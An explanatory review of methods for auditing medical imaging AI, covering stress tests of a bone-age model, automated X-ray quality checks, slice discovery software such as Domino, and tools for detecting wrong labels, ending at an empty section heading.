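Doctors use an X-ray of a child's hand to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. A large difference between bone age and the child's real age can indicate a growth disorder. In 2017, a model from the company 16Bit won a contest for estimating bone age run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) summarise a stress test of the model in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*. They altered X-rays and measured how the model's predictions changed.

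*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models* used 1,425 X-rays from the contest and 1,202 from another collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The researchers rotated and flipped the images, changed the brightness and contrast, inverted the pixels, added a left or right marker, and lowered the resolution from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Of the 21 alterations they tried, 15 significantly changed the model's average error.

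AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reports that turning images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The average predicted age fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months, a drop of just over three years, so many children with normal bones would have appeared to be developing late. The number of clinically significant errors, which would change whether a doctor considers a child's development delayed, normal or advanced, also rose by 30%.

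Someone would probably notice an upside-down hand before relying on the result. When the team presented the test, a 16Bit representative asked how often such changes occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino acknowledged that some were extreme, but said that rotated and overexposed images are not unusual and that milder changes also increased the errors. The size of the shifts is more informative than the number of significant results, because with more than 1,000 images per collection even a trivial shift can be statistically significant.

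The version the team tested in 2021 is no longer publicly available. In *Iterations on a Classic* (2024), Horst, Erickson and Faghani set out to train a bone-age model that would withstand these alterations. Developers usually attempt this through augmentation, adding rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copies of the images to the training set. Augmentation is already standard but does not always work. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a 2021 study of skin-cancer models, simple changes to a photograph produced inconsistent classifications for 16 of 101 lesions.

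### An automated check for chest X-rays

Hospitals and developers can check images for faults before a model processes them. Selby and colleagues in the AIX-COVNET research collaboration built AutoQC, a free program that does this for chest X-rays. It corrects some faults and marks other images for review or exclusion, depending on the user's settings. The team used data from 39 centres in seven countries. They developed the program on collections from the United Kingdom and Spain and tested it on three other collections.

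| Check | What AutoQC does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity scaling | Converts the stored pixel values with a look-up table | Reduced the differences between manufacturers |
| Text and markers | Paints over them to match the surrounding image | Removed all of them in 88.5% of images, some in 2.3% and none in 0.4%; the rest had none |
| Borders | Crops empty areas around the chest | Cropped 4,319 of 7,556 images (57.2%), none of them wrongly |
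| Shape | Checks the ratio of the image's sides | Acceptable range of 0.85 to 1.48, chosen on the development images |
| Image quality | Looks for blur, low contrast, excessive sharpness and large borders | Sensitivity 34.0%, specificity 96.7% |

AutoQC also corrects inverted greyscale and detects side views, rotated images and pacemakers. *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation* reports high sensitivity and specificity for detecting side views and wrongly oriented images.

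The quality check missed about two-thirds of the poor images, mostly because it did not detect scratches or missing pixels. These were especially common in a public COVID-19 collection from the RSNA. When the team excluded images with such damage, sensitivity rose to 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 97%. The check is therefore useful for blur and poor contrast, but a hospital that scans old films would need another way to find scratches.

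About 91% of the images had text or markers, so a model trained on unprocessed X-rays has many potential shortcuts. The team trained networks to identify the direction of the X-ray beam in front views. The network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, which suggests that it had partly relied on text that gave the beam direction. Networks trained without text performed well whether AutoQC had painted over the text or a black box covered it.

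Removing text can also damage an image. In 0.47% of cases, AutoQC misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted over part of the lungs.

### How filtering can remove the sickest patients

Rejecting poor images usually makes a model look more accurate, but it can change which patients are in the cohort. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, and the images are often worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that excluding these images can bias both the model and its test results.

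Suppose a test set has 800 X-rays from the department, 80 of which show a disease, and 200 from portable machines, 60 of which show it. The model detects 90% of the cases in the department's images and 60% of those in the portable ones, so its overall sensitivity is 77% (108 of 140). Removing the portable images raises its sensitivity to 90%, but the model is the same and the test now excludes 43% of the patients with the disease.

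Studies of CT software also suggest that severely ill patients tend to have poorer images. *Deep Learning Automated Segmentation for Muscle and Adipose Tissue* tested a tool on patients with multiple injuries. Most of the tool's poor results came from noisy or low-quality scans, and the next most common cause was a hand or arm in the scan. The tool in *Concordance of Computed Tomography Regional Body Composition Analysis* was inconsistent mainly in critically ill patients.

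Researchers nevertheless often exclude such images from tests. *Comparative Analysis of M4CXR, an LLM-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation Model* left out portable X-rays because of their suboptimal quality. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* tested a commercial product on 1,040 X-rays from a British hospital group, including some from emergency departments and wards, but excluded images with motion, marked rotation, missing anatomy, or metal or clothing artefacts. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the product performs on the patients who are hardest to X-ray.

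Even removing repeated images can change the cohort. Selby and colleagues kept one random X-ray per patient, which prevents a patient with many X-rays from dominating the results. But very ill patients tend to have more X-rays. In the COVID-19 collection described in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, the 15% of patients who died supplied 25% of the images. Keeping one image per patient would reduce their share to 15%. Developers can instead keep all of a patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, and report results both per image and per patient.

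Filtering can create a shortcut if developers apply it unevenly. Suppose they exclude X-rays with pacemakers from the healthy group but keep them in the heart-failure group because cases of the disease are scarce. Every pacemaker in the data then belongs to a patient with heart failure.

Excluding an image from a test is reasonable if the product would also reject it in use and a doctor would then read it as usual. The hospital still needs to know how often this happens and to which patients. Google's eye-screening software in Thailand was 90% accurate in the laboratory, but rural clinics often produced poorer photographs than those used in development. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, staff had to photograph patients again, which caused bottlenecks. A test that left out such photographs would not have revealed the extra work. Researchers can avoid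 this by reporting the share of images rejected, comparing how ill the rejected and accepted patients were, and also reporting sensitivity with every rejected case of disease counted as missed.

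## 2022 to 2026: software that searches for groups of errors

Reviewers can sort errors by scanner, hospital or patient age only if someone recorded those details. Slice discovery software does not need such records. It searches a test set for slices (groups of cases that share a feature) with high error rates. An early attempt, the k-means experiment in the chest-drain study, used the errors only to compare clusters that had already been formed, whereas some later methods use the errors to form the groups.

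Several medical studies build on *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a method from Stanford University. It needs only the images, their labels and the model's predictions, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial product without access to the product's code.

### How Domino forms its groups

Domino first runs each image through a separate network that turns it into a vector, a list of numbers describing the image. Similar images get similar vectors. The team trained this network on pairs of images and texts, such as X-rays and their reports, so an image and a sentence that describes it also get similar vectors.

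The program then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from a fixed number of clusters and estimates what each cluster looks like. An ordinary mixture model would use only the vectors. Domino's also uses the labels and predictions, and looks for the clusters that give the highest value of

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

- ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the clusters fit the data.
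- i runs over the images and j over the clusters, and Σ means "add up".
- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to cluster j.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) measures how well the vector of image i, written zᵢ, fits cluster j. Each cluster has a centre and a spread, and vectors near the centre fit better.
- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of cluster j that has the same label as image i.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) is the share of cluster j for which the model made the same prediction as for image i.
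- γ (gamma) is a weight that the user chooses. It sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance.
- φ stands for everything the program adjusts, namely the clusters' sizes, centres, spreads, and shares of labels and predictions.

At the start, each cluster consists almost entirely of one kind of result, such as false negatives. The program calculates how likely each image is to belong to each cluster, updates the clusters to match, and repeats these two steps. It fits 25 clusters and reports those in which the share of positive labels differs most from the share of positive predictions. A cluster of half false positives and half false negatives would be missed, because the two shares would be equal. Starting with one kind of result per cluster makes such a mixture less likely.

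Domino describes a cluster in words by averaging the cluster's vectors, subtracting the average vector for the most common class in the cluster, and picking the phrase whose vector best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of pneumothorax images might be "pneumothorax". For chest X-rays, Domino chose from about 160,000 report texts.

### What the weight does

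Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax. The model misses the pneumothorax in 40 of the 50 without a chest drain and 10 of the 50 with one. The program has arrived at two clusters of equal size. Cluster A looks like the X-rays without drains, and the model misses the pneumothorax in 80% of that cluster's images. Cluster B looks like the X-rays with drains, and the model misses 20%.

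This example assumes that the vector of an X-ray without a drain fits cluster A nine times as well as cluster B, and that the reverse holds for an X-ray with a drain. A miss is four times as common in A as in B, so it multiplies the odds that an image belongs to A by 4^γ. A correct detection divides the odds by the same factor. The labels are all the same, so they have no effect. The table gives the probability that each kind of X-ray belongs to A.

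| X-rays | Number | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drain, missed | 40 | 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| No drain, found | 10 | 90% | 69% | Under 0.1% |
| Drain, missed | 10 | 10% | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| Drain, found | 40 | 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

If each X-ray is assigned to its more likely cluster, a weight of 0 or 1 puts the 50 X-rays without drains in cluster A. The model missed 80% of them, and a radiologist could see that none has a drain. With a weight of 10, cluster A contains all 50 X-rays the model missed, including 10 with drains. Its error rate is 100%, but only because it is a list of the false negatives.

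Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless used a weight of 10. This can work because a real vector has far more influence than the one in this example. If each of 128 numbers fits cluster A only 10% better than B, the whole vector fits A about 200,000 times better, while a miss at γ = 10 multiplies the odds by about a million. The team advises lowering the weight if the clusters make no sense, and raising it if the model does no worse on them than elsewhere.

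### Tests with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weak groups, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created test cases with known ones. They made some groups rare in the training data, linked others to a shortcut, and gave others wrong labels. Of the 1,235 test cases, 221 used chest X-rays and most of the rest used everyday photographs.

The evaluation used Precision@10, which is the share of the ten images assigned most confidently to a discovered cluster that belong to the planted group. Domino identified the planted group in 36% of the test cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of its other clusters may have reflected real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

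Rare groups were the hardest to find. Domino was sometimes worse at finding shortcuts than a program that only sorted the images into true and false positives and negatives. An auditor starts with the same sorting, which may be enough to find a strong shortcut.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, did better than Domino on a public set of such tests. Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for images with high errors and many links to one another. Precision@10 rose from 36% to 47% for shortcuts, from 53% to 61% for rare groups and from 52% to 61% for wrong labels. These tests used photographs, and Yu and colleagues point out that software scores well on planted faults only by finding groups that somebody has already labelled.

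They also ran the method on CheXpert. In the examples shown, the errors it grouped among healthy patients were all side views, and those among ill patients were all front views. The first pattern is informative, but the second is less so because about 85% of CheXpert images are front views, and five random ones would all be front views about 44% of the time.

### Drains, cables and the gap between men and women

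Earlier studies found that chest X-ray networks did better on one sex than the other for some diseases, even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to look for the cause in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert.

Their method uses vectors from the network under review instead of a separate network, and clusters images with and without the disease separately. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score and the label (0 for healthy, 1 for diseased). This measure needs no threshold and gives more weight to confident errors. For a healthy patient, a score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.81, while a score of 0.6 gives 0.36.

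For pneumothorax, the clusters suggested that the network was using chest drains as a shortcut. It gave higher scores to X-rays with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The written description of the clusters has more drains among the worst-scored pneumothoraces, but a shortcut would produce the opposite, so this may be a slip. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the share was about 50% for both sexes.

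The AUC differed significantly between men and women in the ordinary test set (p < 0.001). When the team balanced the test set so that the same share of men and women had drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). A small gap could remain, but the result suggests that a shortcut based on drains caused much of the apparent difference between the sexes.

For atelectasis, people looked through the best and worst clusters and noticed heart monitor cables. Non-experts then labelled 100 images from each cluster.

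| Label | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

This pattern would be expected if the network used cables as a sign of atelectasis. The team found it by labeling only 400 images. But they did not remove the cables or balance the groups, as they had with drains, so the network may instead be responding to other differences in patients with cables, who may be sicker or more often X-rayed with a portable machine. Some of the false positives may also be real atelectasis that the reports on these closely monitored patients left out.

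### Searching without labels

Hospitals often have no labels for the images analyzed by software already in use. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues therefore removed the label term from Domino's formula and grouped images by appearance and prediction alone. Reviewers still need labels to measure each group's error rate, but they could concentrate their labeling on the groups that look suspicious.

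To test the software, the team added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to CheXpert images, both linked to the disease. The software found groups that matched the effect of the tag without any record of which images had it. On unaltered CheXpert images, it found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. In a collection of skin photographs, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of 5%, so the model must have wrongly flagged about 95% of the benign lesions as malignant.

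A group like this may not represent a kind of patient on which the model does badly. For example, a model might detect 80% of disease cases in every kind of patient. If software puts the images the model flags in one group and the rest in another, sensitivity is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Domino's formula uses predictions to form groups, so it can produce some of this difference by itself.

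The problem appears in the extended results of *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026). They divided 22,281 CheXpert test images into 15 groups and measured how well a network detected enlarged hearts in each.

| Group | What the images share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | | 87% | 47% | 94% |
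| A5 | High scores | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| A10 | High scores, pacemakers, beam from the back, Pacific Islander patients | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| A0 | High body mass index, men | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unknown | 89% | 39% | 96% |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unknown | 91% | 15% | 98% |

A5 is essentially a collection of images that the network flagged, which explains its sensitivity and specificity. Its AUC of 0.67 is probably low partly because the network gave these images such similar scores. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the software's 15 groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age and sex. That comparison overstates the software's advantage if some of its groups differ mainly in the network's predictions. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied much more between the software's groups (8% to 61%)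 than between the recorded ones (10% to 24%).

A10 is a better lead. Many patients with pacemakers have heart disease, so the network may have learned to use the device as a shortcut. Pacemaker annotations covered only 200 of the test images, so this needs checking.

The recorded details could not fully explain seven of the 15 groups. Groups A4 and A14 both contain many support devices, yet the model's sensitivity differs by 24 percentage points between them. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine such groups to find what is missing from the records.

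### Why wrong labels are hard to find

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tested whether Domino works better with radiology reports and DICOM header data as well as images. They planted three faults in networks trained on MIMIC-CXR:

- For pneumothorax, they created a correlation of 0.7 between support devices and the absence of the disease, the reverse of the usual pattern.
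- For enlarged hearts, side views made up only 2% of the positive training images.
- For a network that detected any abnormal finding, they flipped the labels of 30% of the positive front views.

They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, 60 of which came from the weak group. The baseline in the table is the share of all the network's errors that had the planted feature, which is how well a reviewer would do by picking errors at random. The other figures are average Precision@10 scores.

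| Input to the software | Device correlation | Rare view | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image, report and header | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Header | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and header | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Image and header | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

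All seven types of input beat the baseline for the device correlation and the rare view. The header did especially well on the rare view because it lists each image's view. A reviewer could have found that fault more simply by counting the errors for each view.

With flipped labels, only three of the seven beat the baseline, two of them by less than 0.02. The scores averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.57 average for the device correlation. But two-thirds of the errors already came from front views, so a random selection of errors was almost as useful as the software's clusters.

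Liu, Bhatia and Fetit attribute the weak result mainly to the small number of affected images. Noisy training labels also caused errors on images without a finding, and these errors outnumbered those in the planted group. The mixture model favours large clusters, so the clusters around the few positive images were unstable. With the header as the only input, more than half of the runs produced no valid cluster. When the team raised the weak group from 20% to 30% of the test set, scores improved for every type of input.

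Random label errors are also hard for the software to find, because flipping a label doesn't change the image's vector the way a drain or a side view does. Training on such labels may make the network less certain about all positive front views, so the images it gets wrong may have no distinctive appearance.

Wrong labels in the test set are even harder to detect. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit planted theirs in the training data, but an auditor has to deal with both. If the model is right and the label is wrong, yᵢ and ŷᵢ differ exactly as they do when the model is wrong, so Domino's formula can't distinguish the two cases. If a skin fold is labelled as a pneumothorax and the model also predicts one, the prediction counts as correct, just as it does in a manual review of disagreements. Tools that look for individual wrong labels work differently.

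In one preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images more than doubled precision for every type of input except the header alone. But reviewers would still need the correctly classified images for comparison.

### Putting a cluster into words

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit also looked for words that were more common in the reports and headers of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. The software returned "tube" and "line" for the device correlation and "lateral" for the rare view. For the flipped labels it returned "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable chest X-rays are normally front views.

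In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a large language model for this step. Their program finds report sentences that match the network's correctly classified images more closely than its misclassified ones. The language model uses these sentences to suggest features the network may depend on, and the program then compares the network's accuracy on images with and without each feature. In ChestX-ray14, it identified chest tubes as one such feature. The network detected about 98% of the pneumothoraces with a tube and 31% of those without.

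The language model also examined patient records and DICOM headers for mammograms. It found a gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and a gap of 10 points between images stored with opposite greyscale settings. A radiologist might miss the greyscale fault if the viewing software displayed both kinds of image correctly.

The method depends on existing text, and it worked better with real chest X-ray reports than with descriptions generated by other AI models. Ghosh and colleagues leave clinicians out of the search to avoid steering it, then ask them to judge the proposed causes, a judgement the researchers acknowledge is subjective.

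### Software and clinicians compared

The main argument for automation is the number of images. The network in the 2026 CheXpert study was wrong on about 2,900 of its 22,281 test images. Spending one minute on each error would take about 48 hours, and comparing the errors with correct results would take longer.

Software can also group images by features that people hardly notice. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered X-rays by how much coarse and fine detail they contained. They argue that networks learn to ignore noise and blur, so clusters based on a network's vectors may hide these faults. The networks' AUCs varied more between the clusters based on detail than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, in some cases almost twice as much. Some of this variation could come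 from differences between the four image collections they pooled.

Clinicians are better placed than software to find small groups of errors. In the Adelaide audit, a radiologist noticed a possible problem from three errors among six hips with abnormal bones. By contrast, the smallest of the 15 groups in the CheXpert study had 223 images. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear in about 22 of the test images, too few to form a group of that size. If those 22 were in a cluster of 1,000 with an error rate of 13%, misclassifying all of them would raise the rate only to about 15%. Halimi and colleagues combined all clusters of fewer than ten images into one. The AUC for this combined cluster was often much lower than for the main clusters, though sometimes higher, and a reviewer could not tell from it which kind of image caused the difference.

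Clinicians also have to decide what a cluster means and whether it matters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can tell what a cluster means. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a network had failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where it did badly. The researchers then ran the network on other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's average for that object.

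| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery program | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The software helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were still wrong. A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs select the worst examples of a feature, so a group can look coherent even when the network does well on most other images with that feature. Three students saw each group, and all three agreed on its description for only 25% of the groups.

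No published study seems to have given clinicians and slice discovery software the same errors from medical AI and compared what each found. The chest-drain study used both an audit and k-means on one network, but the team already knew about the drains when it judged the clusters. The students in Johnson's study were not medical experts, and looking at randomly chosen errors is a poor substitute for a full audit, in which a radiologist can look at more images and check the patient's history. In a fair test, the organisers would plant several faults, including a rare one, and give some radiologists the software's clusters and others an unsorted test set. They would then check every proposed fault on new images.

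Language models could take over more of the search, but they can also add work. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested a language model on clinical prediction models, some with planted flaws. The language model listed about ten problems per run for a flawed prediction model and more for a sound one. Most of these problems failed the check the researchers had set in advance. The majority were real but minor effects. The researchers recommend that a program test each proposed problem on the prediction model before a person reads the list.

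## 2021 to 2026: finding and correcting wrong labels

Slice discovery software counts every disagreement between the model and the label as the model's error. Other software flags individual labels that are probably wrong, so that clinicians can check those first instead of rereading a whole collection. This second kind works best when the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, but the two are often related when the model was trained on labels from the same source.

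### How many apparent errors are wrong labels

Suppose a test set has 10,000 scans, of which 500 show a disease. The label is wrong for 10% of the diseased scans and 2% of the healthy ones. The model has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%, whether or not the label is right. The table gives the expected counts, rounded to whole scans.

| Scan | Number | Model flags | Model does not flag |
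|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, labelled diseased | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Diseased, labelled healthy | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 190 | 10 | 180 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 9,310 | 466 | 8,844 |

Measured against the labels, the model has 225 false negatives and 511 false positives. The label is wrong in 180 of the false negatives (80%), where the scan is actually healthy, but in only 45 of the false positives (9%). The model's measured sensitivity is 65% (415 of 640), although it actually detects 90% of the true cases.

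Healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by 19 to 1, so a 2% error rate among healthy scans produces nearly four times as many wrong labels as a 10% error rate among diseased ones. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the apparent false negatives. If the labels mostly miss real disease, as labels taken from brief reports often do, it could be better to start with the apparent false positives.

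Rereading all 736 disagreements would find 225 of the 240 wrong labels with about 7% of the work of rereading everything. Most software for finding label errors takes this approach and also ranks the suspicious labels, so that reviewers can stop when their time runs out.

### Ranking the suspicious labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019; journal version 2021) describes one of the most popular methods for finding wrong labels. The user divides the images into four parts, trains a network on three and scores the images in the fourth, then repeats this until every image has a score. Each network scores only images it was not trained on, so it cannot have memorised their labels.

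The program then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average score for that class among the images labelled with it. If an image labelled pneumothorax scores above the threshold for "none", the program flags the label as possibly wrong. Separate thresholds help because networks often give higher scores to some classes, especially more common ones.

In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.70 for "pneumothorax" and 0.90 for "none". The last column gives the priority for rechecking under another method, active label cleaning.

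| X-ray | Label | Score for pneumothorax | Score for none | Confident learning | Priority in active label cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumothorax | 0.85 | 0.15 | Label accepted | −0.26 |
| B | Pneumothorax | 0.05 | 0.95 | Label suspected | 2.80 |
| C | Pneumothorax | 0.40 | 0.60 | Not counted | 0.24 |
| D | None | 0.75 | 0.25 | Label suspected | 0.82 |
| E | None | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not counted | 0.11 |
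| F | None | 0.03 | 0.97 | Label accepted | −0.10 |

Simply comparing labels with the network's highest-scoring answer would also flag C and E. Confident learning leaves them out because neither of their scores reaches its threshold.

The program also estimates the total number of wrong labels. Suppose 100 images are labelled pneumothorax, and 60 pass the threshold for pneumothorax, 20 pass the threshold for no pneumothorax and 20 pass neither. The program applies the 60 to 20 ratio to all 100 images and estimates that 25 labels are wrong.

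Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the image. Medical labels often break this condition. For example, a healthy X-ray with a skin fold is more likely to get a pneumothorax label than one without. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on photographs, handwritten digits and product reviews. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that even on everyday photographs, the errors flagged by confident learning did not match the ones that people recognised.

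Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, also took the cost of rechecking into account. Their program asks for new readings of an image until one answer has a majority, with the original label counting as one vote. Two readers who agree can overturn an obvious mistake, but an ambiguous image may need many more. The program therefore ranks an image with one label by

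priority = −log(p) − H

- p is the network's score for the current label. The first term is large when the network gives that label a low score.
- H is the entropy of the scores, −Σ q log q, where q runs over the scores for all the classes. It is close to 0 when the network strongly favours one class and highest (0.69 with two classes) when the scores are equal.

X-ray B comes first because the network confidently contradicts its label. C is much lower, since the network hardly favours either answer.

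The team simulated the process on 26,684 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, using labels from a panel of radiologists as the truth. About 12.6% of the starting labels (roughly 3,350) were wrong. About 2,100 of these were real disagreements between the NIH labels and the panel, and the team created the rest by flipping labels at random. With a standard network, raising the share of correct labels to 90% took a third of the readings that random selection needed. The entropy term made little difference on these X-rays, so the team left it out of that simulation.

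In one example, the program wrongly flagged a correct label because the network had misclassified lung nodules as signs of pneumonia. Findings that resemble the target disease can therefore waste a reviewer's time in a search for wrong labels, as they do in an ordinary review of false positives.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test set before the training set. In an experiment on photographs with 40% of the labels wrong, a network with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%, below the 46.5% scored by a network with a true accuracy of 65.8%. After the program had selected 10% of the images for relabelling, the better network led by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers also advise against using the network under evaluation to choose which test labels to recheck.

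### Looking inside the network and at its training

A network can memorise wrong labels, and its last layer is especially prone to this. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, January 2026) therefore uses the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before the last layer.

Their program, ALED, reduces each list to a few numbers. One is the image's position along the line between the centres of the two classes, and the others come from random directions. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using a method that gives outliers little influence. It repeats this with ten sets of random directions and averages the results. If an image fits the other class more than twice as well as its own, the program flags the label.

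The team randomly flipped 5% of the labels in four medical datasets and compared ALED with confident learning. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, for a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

| Images | Confident learning: share of wrong labels found | Confident learning: share of flagged labels that were wrong | ALED: share of wrong labels found | ALED: share of flagged labels that were wrong |
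|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Retinal photographs | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

Much of ALED's advantage came from where it set its threshold. The two methods often ranked the labels about equally well, so a reviewer working down a ranked list might notice a smaller difference than the one in the table. The advantage also shrank when the networks had not been pretrained. Neither method worked well on the breast images, probably because only 546 were available for training.

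In another test, with 10% of the labels flipped, Chaudhry and colleagues deleted the chest X-rays that each method flagged and retrained the network. This reduced its errors on a clean test set by 33.8% with ALED and by 6.2% with confident learning. They argue that in a large training set, losing some correctly labelled images does less harm than keeping wrong labels. But deleting flagged images from a test set would be a mistake, because many of them are difficult cases with correct labels, and removing them would raise the model's score.

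In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (July 2026), Zhang, Shou and colleagues instead looked for wrong labels by tracking a network's loss on each image during training. The loss measures how far the network's score for an image is from the label. It usually falls quickly if the label is right, but may stay high or fluctuate if the label contradicts what the network has learned from similar images. The team recorded each image's loss over eight rounds of training, summarised the sequence in six numbers, such as its average and the size of its largest drop, and used k-means to divide the images into two groups.

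They tested this on 10,788 retinal photographs, after flipping the labels of 648. The method found 488 of these (75%) and also flagged 492 correct labels. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with 6% in the whole collection. After the team corrected the wrong labels it had found and retrained the network, the network's best accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%. That is eight more correct answers on a test set of 1,400 images, which could be chance. They did not compare the method with others.

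The wrong labels that the method missed included those on poor images of diseased eyes, images of small lesions, and images of healthy eyes in which water spots or reflections resembled disease. People are also most likely to mislabel such images. The wrong labels in the tests by Zhang and by Chaudhry were all random, so an obviously diseased eye was as likely to be mislabeled as a borderline one. Both methods would probably find a smaller share of clinicians' errors than they found of the random ones.

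### When the model has learned the wrong labels

A network cannot reveal labelling errors it has learned to repeat, such as those in the "emphysema" labels of ChestX-ray14. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors of this kind may go undetected.

Suppose the model in the worked example repeats 80% of the wrong labels and still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the correctly labelled scans. It now flags 152 of the 190 healthy scans labelled diseased and misses 40 of the 50 diseased scans labelled healthy. In total, it detects 415 of the 500 diseased scans, a true sensitivity of 83%.

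If reviewers correct only the disagreements, the 152 healthy scans still count as true positives and the 40 missed cases still count as true negatives. The model then appears to find 567 of 612 diseased scans, or 93%.

| | Model's errors unrelated to label errors | Model repeats 80% of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels found by checking disagreements | 225 of 240 | 48 of 240 |
| Sensitivity on the original labels | 65% | 87% |
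| Sensitivity after correcting disagreements | 91% | 93% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 83% |

The model that learned the wrong labels is worse at finding disease, yet it scores higher both before and after the correction.

Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an established but imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the resulting figures in its March 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The guidance explains that the correction can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it can only make the new test look better. Even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

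In the guidance's example of 220 people, a new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people whom the established test classifies as positive (91%). Correcting the results where the two tests disagree raises the figure to 45 of 46 (98%). But the new test's true sensitivity is 44 of 51 (86%), because both tests missed the same six people with the disease and wrongly flagged the same person without it.

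The practice has continued in laboratory medicine. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that further testing left 34 of 62 discrepant results unresolved, and then gives an improved positive agreement of 95.3%. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, the researchers also investigated discrepancies but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. An imaging audit can likewise list the wrong labels and leave the original score unchanged.

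### Rechecking some of the agreements

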